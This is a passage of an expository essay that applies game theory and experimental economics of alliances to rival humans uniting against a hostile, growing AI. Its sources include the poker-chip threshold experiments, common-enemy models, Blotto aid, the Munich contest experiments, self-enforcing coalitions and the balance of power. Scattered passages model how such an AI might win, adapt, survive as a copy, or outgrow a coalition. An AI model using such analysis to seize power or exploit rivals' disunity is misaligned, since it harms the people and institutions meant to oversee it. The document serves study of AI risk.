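In the other 20 groups, the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel set it after everyone had paid. All 20 suffered the disaster. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. On average, the students proposed that their group buy about 166 chips and pledged a total of about 157, but the group bought fewer than 80. At least three-quarters of the students bought fewer than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the target bought at least as many as they had pledged.

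The reason is how much a single chip changes the chance of disaster. If the target is exactly 150 and the group is about to reach it, one missing chip costs each member €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 20 chips wide, and the group is about to reach the top of the range, one missing chip adds only a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. A student who holds back that chip has an expected loss of €0.75 but saves €0.95 (the €1 price minus the €0.05 return). With a range of 10 chips, the expected loss is €1.50, so buying the chip is worthwhile. The expected loss equals the saving when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

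Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction on another 500 students, again in groups of ten:

| Possible targets | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
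| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, no group escaped.

Students playing once for a few euros are very different from governments facing an AI, and a real danger won't come with a clearly defined range. Still, in the experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss, the equivalent of an AI's victory, did not harm cooperation, while uncertainty about how much effort would prevent it made cooperation collapse. The designer who wanted a secret, growing AI in his successor to The Endgame would leave his players unsure how much effort they needed to stop it. They might then fail to unite even if they all believed in the danger.

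*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none. Talking also helped in the experiment described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020). Players who could tell one another how they felt about the group's prospects did better, because the cooperative ones did not give up after the group had fallen behind, but genuine free riders did not change their behaviour.

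### Whether a harsher threat helps

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews research on the idea, often assumed to be true, that a worse enemy makes for a closer alliance. The enemy may be a person, a group or nature. In one line of theory, a common enemy makes each player's effort more critical. Another draws on group psychology.

The argument about critical effort can be tested in the five-player game by changing the number of contributors needed and leaving everything else alone:

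| Contributors needed | Tipping point | Rate above the tipping point | Chance that the defence succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.33 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 100% |

A stronger enemy leaves less room for free riding, so once the players have some confidence in one another, they contribute more often and the defence succeeds more often. De Jaegher's *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (2020) similarly concludes that needing more contributors may help cooperation evolve among animals that hunt large prey or defend a territory together. But a stronger enemy also raises the tipping point. Somebody will usually act if one defender can stop the enemy, but if all five are needed, each player must believe that the others are at least 67% likely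 to act before it will act itself.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much an ally gives up by helping. Suppose two allies guard something worth 10 to each of them. It has two entrances, and each ally can guard one. An attack comes at one entrance, chosen at random, and succeeds if nobody is there. The allies are certain to lose what they are guarding if neither entrance is guarded, have an even chance of keeping it if one is, and are safe if both are. Each guard therefore adds 5 to each ally's expected payoff.

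If there are two random attacks instead of one, a single guard holds out only a quarter of the time. Guarding alone is then worth 2.5, and joining an ally who is already on guard is worth 7.5. If guarding costs 6, the allies face a prisoner's dilemma when there is one attack, because neither would guard whatever the other did. A second attack makes cooperation possible, since each is now willing to guard if the other does. If guarding costs 4, a second attack can make cooperation harder. Each ally would guard against one attack whatever the other did, but with two attacks, an ally who expects to be alone won't guard, so both may stay away.

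In *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, De Jaegher (2019) found that in models of both joint defence and joint production, greater adversity encourages similar players to cooperate when cooperating requires a large sacrifice and deters them when it requires a small one.

An intelligent enemy, by contrast, can look for the unguarded entrance, so one guard alone is useless and adding the second is worth the full 10. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* compares natural threats with intelligent enemies. In its model, defence against a natural threat is worth the sum of the players' efforts, which gives a prisoner's dilemma. Defence against an enemy is only as good as the smallest effort, which gives a stag hunt, where each player wants to cooperate only if the other does. An intelligent enemy thus removes the temptation to free ride on a partner who cooperates, but each player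 may still fear being the only one to cooperate. The paper adds that a well-meaning government facing a natural threat may prefer not to tell its public that there is no enemy behind it.

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, found that an attacker's intelligence changes the allies' behaviour only if the allies set up their defences first and in plain view, so that the attacker can see who has not defended. The attacker must also be unable to commit to striking at random. If it could, the allies would be back in the game against nature.

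*By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) models an enemy that changes its strength in response to the allies. A harsher threat encouraged cooperation in fewer cases than when the enemy's strength was fixed, and only where the defenders' efforts depended least on one another. It still discouraged cooperation where those efforts depended heavily on one another and cooperating required little sacrifice. So the common-enemy effect looks least dependable against an opponent that adapts, as a capable AI would.

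An enemy can also attack the links between allies. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) models players who build a network that an enemy tries to break. The enemy is sure to attack a link that only some of the players have formed. This can lead them to build an efficient network together, but it can also make the network fall apart.

Outside pressure can also reduce the reward for betraying an ally. In *Controlling Alliances Through Executing Pressure*, Khodarinova, Binner and colleagues start with two companies in a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, a company that attacks a passive partner takes 5 points' worth of its market but loses 2 points of benefits from the alliance. A third company then attacks both. The strength of its attack, between 0 and 1, is the fraction it captures of whatever market each one holds. The more it captures, the less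 a company gains by attacking its partner. If the third company attacks both with equal strength, keeping the alliance becomes an equilibrium at a strength of about 0.43, and above 0.6 each company does better to keep it whatever the other does.

Uneven pressure does not unite the two companies. If the third company attacks one with a strength of 0.2 and the other with 0.8, the one under less pressure attacks its partner, which is too hard pressed to fight back. If the market is not very valuable, the third company earns more from a moderate, uneven attack that leaves the other two fighting than from an all-out attack that unites them.

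### Large allies and small ones

Defence can improve gradually, without a fixed threshold. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), each additional soldier makes every ally a little safer. Defence is then a public good, because it is hard to exclude an ally from it and protecting one more ally takes little or nothing away from the others. Olson and Zeckhauser asked how much defence each country would supply if it considered only its own interest.

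Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a unit of defence costs either country 3. Once the two have D units between them, one more is worth 10 − D to Big Atlantis and half as much to Little Atlantis. Alone, each country would buy defence until the next unit was worth only what it cost, so Big Atlantis would buy 7 units and Little Atlantis 4.

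When they ally, each also benefits from the other's units. Big Atlantis still wants 7 in all, so it will supply whatever Little Atlantis doesn't. Little Atlantis would never pay for a fifth unit, so it buys none when it already has 7. In the only equilibrium, Big Atlantis supplies all 7 units and Little Atlantis supplies none.

The alliance also has too little defence. At 8 units, one more unit is worth 2 to Big Atlantis and 1 to Little Atlantis, which together equal its cost of 3. Eight would therefore be best for the pair, but Big Atlantis stops at 7 because it ignores the benefit to its ally. If they split the cost of every unit two to one, in proportion to their gains, both would choose 8.

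In practice, small allies rarely contribute nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that free protection leaves a country with more money, and it will normally spend some of that on defence. This makes the imbalance less extreme. In an all-out war the imbalance may disappear, because a country fighting for its survival may put everything it can spare into defence, however much its allies contribute. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. The allies' total effort would still be too small, because each country would ignore how much its efforts benefit the others.

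They tested the theory on 14 members of NATO, the Western military alliance, using 1964 figures. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Portugal, for example, had the second smallest economy but the second highest share, 7.7%.

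Portugal was also using its army against an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser expected such private uses to reduce free riding, because a country that builds an army for its own purposes also strengthens the alliance. They conclude that allies who distrust one another may have larger combined forces than close friends would, although they will coordinate them less well. For the same reason, rivals preparing for a quarrel over the spoils could be better armed against the AI.

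A large ally has trouble making a small one contribute. It cannot credibly threaten to leave the small ally undefended, because the enemy would grow stronger by conquering it. The large ally would also lose more by withholding its own forces, because it values them more highly. One way to make small members' decisions decisive again is a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

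Differences in size also reverse the effect of a harsher threat. In De Jaegher's models, when the players are very unequal, greater adversity discourages cooperation if its cost is high and encourages it if its cost is low. In the example of the two entrances, suppose that what lies behind them is worth 18 to one ally and 2 to the other, and that guarding costs 6. Facing one random attack, the large ally guards alone, since an even chance of saving 18 is worth 9. Facing two, its chance of holding out drops to a quarter, which is worth only 4.5, so it stops guarding. The small ally never guards, because it has only 2 to save. If guarding costs 1.2 instead, the small ally free rides when there is one attack, because its help is worth only 1 to it, but joins in when there are two, because its help is then worth 1.5.

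### Why a player might arm its ally

So far, an ally's efforts have protected everyone directly. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, instead study two players who fight the same enemy on separate fronts, each caring only about its own. The paper shows that one player may still gain by giving some of its forces to the other, even though nobody can enforce repayment, because the gift can draw the enemy away from the giver's front.

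*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) uses a version called the coalitional General Lotto game. Each front has several prizes, and whoever commits more force to a prize wins it. Both sides keep their plans secret and may randomise them, as long as they stay within budget on average. Let V be the total value of the prizes on a front, X the ally's force there and E the force the enemy sends. When both sides play optimally, the ally can expect to win VX/(2E) if the enemy has at least as much force on that front, and V(1 − E/(2X)) if it has less.

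In their example, the poorer ally has a budget of 0.4 and fights for prizes worth 12, while the richer ally has 1.2 and fights for prizes worth 10. The enemy has a budget of 1, which it divides so that a little more force would gain it the same amount on either front. Let V be the value of the prizes on a front, X the ally's budget and E the force the enemy sends there. An extra unit of force gains the enemy VX/(2E²) against the poorer ally, whom it outnumbers, and V/(2X) against the richer ally, who outnumbers it. Setting (12 × 0.4)/(2E²) equal to 10/(2 × 1.2) gives E² = 0.576, so the enemy sends about 0.76 against the poorer ally and 0.24 against the richer one.

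Now suppose the richer ally gives 0.2 to the poorer one, so the poorer ally's budget becomes 0.6 and the richer ally's 1.0. If the enemy kept its forces where they were, an extra unit would gain it 6.25 against the poorer ally and only 5 against the richer one. Extra force achieves little against a nearly beaten opponent, but the gift has strengthened the poorer ally, so extra force is worth more there. The enemy shifts forces to the poorer ally's front until both gains are 5, with about 0.85 on that front and 0.15 on the other.

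| | Before the gift | After the gift, if the enemy stayed put | After the enemy moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enemy's force against the poorer ally** | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| **Enemy's force against the richer ally** | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| **Poorer ally's payoff** | 3.16 | 4.74 | 4.24 |
| **Richer ally's payoff** | 9.00 | 8.79 | 9.24 |

The richer ally loses about 0.2 by making the gift and gains about 0.45 from the enemy's move. The poorer ally faces more of the enemy's force but is still much better off.

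The whole benefit to the giver comes from the enemy's reaction. If the enemy cannot see the gift, or has already fixed its plans, the gift only weakens the giver. Kovenock and Roberson think it reasonable to assume the enemy will notice, since allies take time to agree on transfers and often announce them publicly. They suggest that the model may help explain why the United States sent the Soviet Union between $9 billion and $11 billion of aid during the Second World War, apparently without expecting repayment.

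An ally can give too much. In the example, the richer ally does best by giving about 0.3, for a payoff of 9.27. If it gives more than about 0.47, it has less force per point of prizes than its partner does, and the enemy turns on it. A gift of 0.5 would cut its payoff to about 4.8.

The model also leaves out two things that would matter against a hostile AI. The richer ally has more reason to give aid if the AI's victory on one front would eventually doom both allies. But the poorer ally keeps its new weapons after the war and could use them against the richer one, since the two may then be fighting over the spoils.

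### Giving aid in the dark

The richer ally needs a rough estimate of the enemy's strength before it gives anything away. Hakobyan and colleagues asked when a gift would benefit both allies for every enemy budget within a given percentage of their estimate. In the example, such gifts exist for errors of up to about 24%, and 0.2 is one of them. If the enemy's budget is really 1.24, this gift still raises the richer ally's payoff, but only from about 8.00 to 8.04.

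A self-interested richer ally has no reason to give to the poorer one when the enemy is too weak to attack both. An enemy with a budget below about 0.76 sends everything against the poorer ally, because any force it sent to the other front would gain it less. If its budget is really 0.6, the richer ally wins all 10 points with or without the gift, since there is no attack on it for the gift to draw away. The gift still raises the poorer ally's winnings from 4 points to 6.

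This is almost the opposite of what happened with the poker chips, where players gave up because they could not tell how much effort would be enough. An ally that overestimates the AI may hand over forces for no return, and an ally that knows this could happen may wait for better intelligence first.

Errors about an ally do less harm in this example. Putting its numbers into the condition that Hakobyan and colleagues derive shows that each ally's estimate of the other's budget can be off by up to about 74%. The recipient can learn from the offer of a gift itself, because a rational giver makes one only if it expects to remain the harder target afterwards. Hakobyan and colleagues also prove that for any error below 100%, some games have a gift that is sure to benefit both allies. Such games become rarer as the error grows, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of allies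 is in one.

Allies can also transfer prizes instead of forces. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2026) lets one player give up some of its prizes so that the other can fight for them, much as a company might agree to stay out of a market. If the aim is the largest combined payoff, this works exactly as well as giving forces. Both methods even out the allies' force per point of prizes, so neither ally is an easier target for the enemy. In one of the paper's examples, where the richer ally has 1.6 rather than 1.2, either method can raise the combined payoff from about 12.4 to 16.5.

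But a larger total doesn't help an ally that ends up with less. In that example, the poorer ally would have to give up prizes worth 7.6 of its 12 points to reach the larger total. Shah and Marden found that gifts of forces alone, or of prizes alone, benefit both allies only in some games. When the allies can exchange forces and prizes at once, almost every game has a deal that benefits both allies. A diplomatic system that lets players trade only weapons or only territory therefore rules out some alliances that both sides would have wanted.

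## Which alliances survive the enemy's defeat

Allies who fight on separate fronts can each keep what they win, but allies who win a single prize together have to divide it. If they expect to fight over it, victory is worth less to them from the start. In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) studied how much this weakens an alliance and how former allies treat each other once the enemy is gone.

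### A prize the allies must divide

In the model, two allies fight a single opponent for a prize worth V. All three choose how much effort to spend and cannot recover it, whether they win or lose. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the allies spend 30 units between them and the opponent spends 60, the allies have a one-in-three chance of winning.

Let X be the allies' joint effort, Y the opponent's effort, and v the value of victory to each ally. One more unit of effort from an ally raises the alliance's chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)². The ally stops adding effort when another unit would add only one unit of expected value, so vY/(X + Y)² = 1. The opponent would keep the whole prize, worth V, so it stops when VX/(X + Y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if X/Y = v/V. If victory is worth half as much to each ally as to the opponent, the two allies together exert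 half as much effort as the opponent does.

If the allies will split the prize equally, v is V/2, so Y = 2X. The opponent's condition becomes VX/(9X²) = 1. The allies' joint effort X is therefore V/9, and the opponent's effort Y is 2V/9.

If the allies must instead fight each other for the prize, they enter a second contest on the same terms. When both spend y, one more unit of spending is worth Vy/(2y)², or V/(4y), to either ally, so each spends V/4. Each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, so defeating the opponent is worth V/2 − V/4, or V/4, to each ally. Now Y = 4X, and the opponent's condition gives a joint effort of V/25 against the opponent's 4V/25.

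With a prize of 450, two allies who acted as a single player would spend 112.5 and win half the time. Allies who decide separately but expect to share the prize peacefully spend a total of 50 against the opponent's 100, and win a third of the time. If they expect to fight each other over the prize, they spend 18 against 72 and win a fifth of the time. Free riding therefore accounts for most of the lost effort, since each ally counts only its own half of the prize, and the expected fight removes most of the effort that remains.

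Losing this contest only denies an ally the prize, but a hostile AI's victory would also do harm. If defeat cost each ally a further 450, victory would be worth 675 to an ally that expected to share the prize and 562.5 to one that expected to fight over it. The alliance would win 60% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. Expecting to fight over the prize reduces the alliance's chance of winning most when the allies have little else to lose.

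### What students did in Munich

The researchers ran the experiment at the University of Munich in 2010, with 240 students and a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. Each student remained either an ally or a lone opponent for 12 rounds, but the computer reshuffled the groups each round. After everyone had chosen an effort between 0 and 250, a wheel of fortune with segments proportional to the efforts picked the winner.

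The experiment had four versions. In the first, victorious allies split the prize equally. The second doubled the prize to 900 tokens and the maximum effort to 500. Efforts roughly doubled too, so the students were evidently responding to the money. In the third, victorious allies had to fight each other for the prize. In the fourth, pairs of strangers fought each other for 450 tokens without first fighting a common enemy together.

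In the 2010 working paper, Ke and colleagues reported results that imply the following average efforts with the 450-token prize:

| | Predicted | Observed in rounds 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two allies together, equal split** | 50 | 148 |
| **Their opponent** | 100 | 137 |
| **Two allies together, fight to follow** | 18 | 134 |
| **Their opponent** | 72 | 165 |
| **Each former ally in the fight over the prize** | 112.5 | 172 |
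| **Each stranger in the same kind of fight** | 112.5 | 180 |

Nearly everyone spent far more than the theory predicts, as people usually do in such contests, perhaps because they enjoy winning. The allies overspent most, and roughly matched their opponent's spending. Neither the drop from 148 to 134 nor the difference between former allies and strangers was statistically significant. The working paper therefore concluded that the prospect of infighting did not discourage allies, and that having fought together did not change how hard they fought each other.

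A former ally who spent 172 tokens on that infighting for an even chance at 450 could expect to gain only 53. On these averages, an ally who faced a fight after victory lost about 43 tokens a round overall, while one who would share peacefully gained about 43.

The 2013 article reverses both conclusions. It reports that allies put less into the common fight because they foresee the infighting, and that former allies fight each other harder than strangers do. A 2011 version by Ke and colleagues still had the old conclusions, but the conference version by Konrad, Ke and Morath (2012), also titled *Brothers in Arms*, had the new ones.

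The published summaries don't explain the change. The Max Planck Society's press release *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012) puts the joint effort of peacefully sharing allies at only half their opponent's, but in the working paper they slightly outspent the opponent. The final version may rest on new data, or the press release may have mistakenly given individual effort as joint effort, since each ally in the working paper spent about half as much as the opponent.

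The article is more reliable, partly because the working paper's evidence for "no difference" was weak. Only 24 students played the strangers' version. Allies who expected to fight each other did spend a little less, and their opponents a little more, which cut the alliance's share of total effort from about 52% to 45%. In both papers, people who had fought on the same side did not go easy on each other afterwards.

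The students expressed more goodwill in a questionnaire than they showed in their choices. In the working paper, 37.5% of allies who faced a fight after victory said they had tried to limit what both sides spent on it, compared with 16.7% of strangers. But in the early rounds, students spent more against a partner who had spent heavily against the opponent. They apparently took the partner's effort as a warning of how hard the partner would fight them, rather than as a favour to return.

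The working paper also cites a historian's account that Britain and France cooperated on economic matters for most of the First World War, then became the main competitors for German compensation once victory looked certain.

### Unequal shares and promises of peace

Real allies can usually choose whether to fight over the spoils. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) gave 282 students that choice. After a victory, each ally voted either to split the 450 tokens or to fight for all of them. The allies followed the vote if they agreed, and fought with a probability of 90% if they disagreed.

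A self-interested ally should always vote to split. An equal share is 225 tokens, whereas a fight should be worth only 112.5 after both sides pay for their efforts. Splitting is still better if one ally gets 70% and the other 30%, because even the smaller share is 135 tokens. In the unequal version, students learned who would get which share only after they had won, so each ally had the same expected share when fighting the opponent as in the equal version.

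In two further versions with equal shares, each ally had to declare at the start whether it intended to split or fight. The declaration was not binding. It was private in one version and visible to everyone in the other.

| | Allies who voted to fight | Winning alliances that ended up fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| **Shares of 70% and 30%** | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| **Equal shares, private declarations** | 16.8% | 27.5% |
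| **Equal shares, public declarations** | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Unequal shares more than doubled the rate of infighting. Most of the increase came from the allies due the smaller share, who were about 31 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than those due the larger one. Former allies who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, so a disadvantaged ally who chose to fight gave up a safe 135 tokens for a gamble worth about 60.

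The researchers suggest that these players cared about how they did relative to their partner. Peace would have left them 180 tokens behind, while a fight gave both partners the same chance of winning. Allies seem to have expected the infighting, because each put an estimated 17 tokens less into the common fight than allies with equal shares, who put in about 54. This supports the 2013 article, since the prospect of infighting again weakened the alliance against its opponent.

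Declarations of peace did not help. In the public version, 89% of declarations promised a peaceful split, but winning alliances fought about as often as they did without declarations. Most of the students who went back on a public declaration had promised peace and then voted to fight. Declarations of war had more effect. When an ally publicly announced that it meant to fight, its partner spent about 31 fewer tokens against the common opponent. A partner learns little from a promise of peace, because a player who plans to fight also has a strong reason to make one. A declaration of war is more informative because that player has no similar reason to announce the fight in advance.

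The more an ally had outspent its partner against the common opponent, the more likely it was to vote for a fight, by about 5 percentage points for a gap of 50 tokens. Fights were also fiercer when the gap was large. Free riding therefore weakens an alliance during the war and makes a quarrel more likely afterwards. The ally that spent more may resent its partner for doing too little, or may want to recover what it spent.

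Agreeing on the division before the conflict begins, as the Max Planck Society advised, does not guarantee that an alliance will survive. In the later experiment, allies always knew the terms of peace before they voted, yet about a quarter of winning alliances still fought when the terms were equal. The division also has to seem fair to the ally who gets less, or the allies have to be unable to reopen it.

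In both experiments the researchers decided who would be allies. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) let players choose. Players who chose their alliance coped better with free riding than players forced into one. But players determined to spend more than average preferred to stand alone. When the experimenters forced them into an alliance, they spent even more and their partners spent less. The most committed fighters may be the hardest to recruit, because they expect others to exploit them.

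### Alliances that no plotter can safely break

In an alliance of two, the only possible betrayal is one ally turning on the other, but in a larger alliance some allies can combine to remove the rest, and those who remain may then turn on one another. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, worked out which groups survive this process. They had in mind the powerful people around a dictator, where no court can enforce a promise. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, still list the breakdown of such a supporting coalition among the main internal dangers to an undemocratic regime.

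Each player in the theory has a fixed amount of power. A subgroup of the remaining players can take over if it has more than half of their combined power. It then removes everyone else, and its members divide the resources in proportion to their power. Each player wants above all to be in the final group. It also wants that group to have as little total power as possible, since that makes its own share larger.

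A group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to take over and itself self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest groups first and work up. A single player is self-enforcing because it contains no smaller group.

An alliance between two players with powers of 3 and 5 won't last. The stronger player has more than half of their combined power of 8, so it can remove the weaker one and keep everything. The same is true of any two allies with unequal power, however small the difference.

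If three allies, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5, none of them has more than half of the total. Any two could remove the third and gain larger shares, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. So A refuses to plot with either of the others, and B refuses to plot with C. That rules out every possible pair, so the three stay together. In general, three unequal allies last as long as none of them is stronger than the other two combined.

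Adding a fourth player, D, with a power of 10 brings the total to 22, so D falls just short of ruling alone. A, B and C have 12 between them, enough to remove D, and they can trust one another afterwards. D cannot offer any of them a safe alternative, because in a group with one or two of them it would have more than half of the power and could remove its partners. The three weaker players therefore remove D and stay together.

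Suppose instead that the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10. A, B and C again have enough power to remove D, with 13 of the total 23. But C would then have 7 of the remaining 13 and could remove A and B, so A and B refuse to take part. A group of B, C and D is safe, because D's power of 10 is less than its partners' combined 11. These three remove A, the weakest player, and D, the strongest, survives.

An ally's growth can have the same effect. In the earlier example, A, B, C and D had powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. If C grows from 5 to 9, it becomes stronger than A and B combined, so the alliance of the three weaker players no longer holds. Two groups are now self-enforcing: A, C and D, with a total power of 22, and B, C and D, with 23. The theory predicts that the group with less total power will form, because both C and D get more in it. A, C and D therefore remain, and B is excluded even though it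 is stronger than A.

| Powers of A, B, C and D | Who remains | Their shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | A, B, C | 25%, 33%, 42% |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | B, C, D | 19%, 33%, 48% |
| 3, 4, 9, 10 | A, C, D | 14%, 41%, 45% |

When C grows, its share falls from 42% to 41%, and D gets the largest share instead of being removed. C would do better to destroy some of its own power in front of the others. If it cut its power from 9 to 6.5, A and B could trust it again, the three would remove D, and C would get 48%.

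Small differences in strength between allies can also change the result. In the opening example, three rivals with a strength of 4 each faced an AI with a strength of 10. The theory normally rules out exact ties, but its rule can still be applied to them. Two players with exactly 4 each can trust one another because neither has more than half of their combined strength, so any two rivals could safely remove the third after defeating the AI. No rival can therefore be sure of surviving the victory, and under the rule all four players remain, including the AI. If the rivals' strengths are 3.9, 4 and 4.1 instead, no pair is safe, because one member would always have more than half of the pair's strength. The three can then trust one another and remove the AI.

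Making betrayal harder between two players can likewise endanger a third. Suppose players A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. If a group needs just over half of the total power to take over, B and C can't trust each other to remove A, because C has 56% of their combined power and could then remove B. If the threshold rises to 60%, C can no longer do this, so B and C can trust each other. Together they have 75% of the three players' power, so they remove A.

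When all the players have nearly equal power and a bare majority is enough, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing, with each size one more than double the last. In a group of five, three members can take over and then trust one another, which puts the other two in danger. A group of seven stays together because a majority needs at least four players, and no group of four, five or six is self-enforcing. Adding a member to an alliance of near-equals can therefore make it either more or less stable after a victory.

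### When the enemy cannot join the winners

In these examples, D is an ordinary rival who will take a share if the others offer one. A hostile AI may not, so a group that includes it may not be a real option. If D is a hostile AI and the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, A and B must choose between letting the AI win and helping C, who will remove them afterwards. Like the trailing players in games with a single winner, they have a reason to fight the AI only if its victory would be worse for them than C's.

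Three of the theory's assumptions matter a great deal here. One is that taking over uses up almost none of the resources. In the case with powers of 3, 4, 9 and 10, A, C and D gain by removing B because they take over its 15% share. If the fight destroyed more than 15% of the resources, all three would do better to keep B and share in proportion to power. In the Munich working paper, two former allies spent about 344 tokens fighting over a prize of 450. Where infighting is that destructive, groups that are unstable under the theory may well stay together if the players can foresee the waste. Many of the students evidently could not foresee it or did not mind it.

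The sharing rule is also fixed. B would accept A's smaller share to avoid removal, and C and D would lose nothing by agreeing, but B cannot offer this under the rule. If players could bargain over shares, a strong ally might keep its partners loyal by promising them part of its own share, although they would have to wonder whether it would keep that promise once they were no longer useful.

Finally, a player who has been removed never comes back. If C and D remove B, they cannot call on it for help when they later fall out with each other, so each player has to look ahead to the last stage before agreeing to the first. In practice, a defeated government or company may recover, and a copy of a defeated AI might survive, so a removed player could later become an ally.

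### Keeping a rival in reserve

Players may also spare a rival because they expect to need it. This idea is central to the balance of power, which scholars have treated both as a theory of how states form coalitions and as advice on how to keep the peace. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) formalizes the theory by assuming that leaders want more resources but also want to ensure their own survival. Resources are power in this theory, so a state that captures territory becomes stronger, and a state with more than half of all resources can conquer everyone else.

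Suppose A, B and C again have 3, 4 and 5 of the 12 units, and B and C threaten to conquer A. A can survive by giving 1 unit, a third of its resources, to C, which then has 6, exactly half. C can't conquer A and B together, since they also have 6. It has nothing more to gain from a war alongside B, because B would never help it get more than half. And B now has good reason to protect A, because if C captured even part of A's remaining 2 units, C would have more than half and could conquer B as well.

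A state can defend itself in this way if it is essential, meaning that it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose one state has 1 unit and three others have 4 each. The small state is not essential, because any two of the larger states can win without it, and it would lose with only one of them, since together they would have just 5 of the 13 units. The larger states can therefore divide it up.

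The two theories give different results for the four-player examples. With 2, 4, 7 and 10 units, A is essential because A and D together have 12 of the 23 units and neither has a majority alone. A therefore survives in Niou and Ordeshook's balance-of-power theory, but B, C and D remove it in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's. With 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, all four players are again essential, so D also survives in the balance-of-power theory. The results differ largely because a threatened player in that theory can hand over resources and so change who is dangerous to whom. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's theory, its power is fixed and it can only wait for the majority's decision.

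The balance-of-power result is less comforting when D is a hostile AI. If B fears C more than the AI, B might prolong the war or avoid destroying the AI completely, hoping that the AI will keep C from attacking B next. The alliance could then defeat the AI's attack but leave the AI a threat.

Later work made the idea of stability more precise. *Balance of Power and System Stability* explains that researchers in this field call a system of states stable when every state can guarantee its own survival, which allows for a good deal of conflict. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, found that systems with two to five players can be stable even when one player's gain is always another's loss, and that conflict helps to stabilise them. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, modelled states with no outside power to enforce their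 agreements, and found at least one world, though an abstract one, in which competition alone keeps every state sovereign.

In their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose distinguish the survival of states from a stricter condition they call resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. In the example above, A survived by giving away a third of what it had, so every member of an alliance could survive while the weaker ones steadily lost ground to the stronger ones.

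Former enemies sometimes join forces on this kind of calculation. Niou and a colleague cite the Chinese Communist leader Mao Zedong and his Nationalist rival Chiang Kai-shek, who allied against the Japanese invasion during the Second World War. The alliance worked against Japan but did not reconcile the two sides. Mao later credited his victory in the civil war to the principle of allying with a lesser enemy against the most immediate one.

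A rival is useful as a counterweight only while it is too weak to win alone. The 1989 book extends the theory to growing resources and preventive wars, and growth is the main reason to doubt that players could safely spare a hostile AI to use as a counterweight. If A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, an AI with a power of 10 needs at least one partner to win. If the AI grows past 12 while the other three stay the same, it can win alone even if they all unite against it.

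## Promises without an enforcer: talk, repetition and reputation

Allies can promise not to desert, cheat or attack one another, but often nobody will force them to keep their word. In the experiments described so far, such promises sometimes worked anyway. When students knew how many poker chips would prevent a disaster, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. But allies who publicly promised to split a prize fought over it about as often as allies who had made no promise. The two experiments differed in what a player could gain by breaking a promise.

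### When talk carries information

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests of whether to believe a speaker's stated plan. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to carry out the plan would want the listener to believe it.

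In the opening example, where three rivals, each with a strength of 4, face an AI with a strength of 10, the promise "I will join the fight" passes both tests. A rival that expects the other two to join gets 3 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it will want to keep its promise. A rival that plans to stay out gets 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by deceiving them. Talk could therefore be enough to form this alliance.

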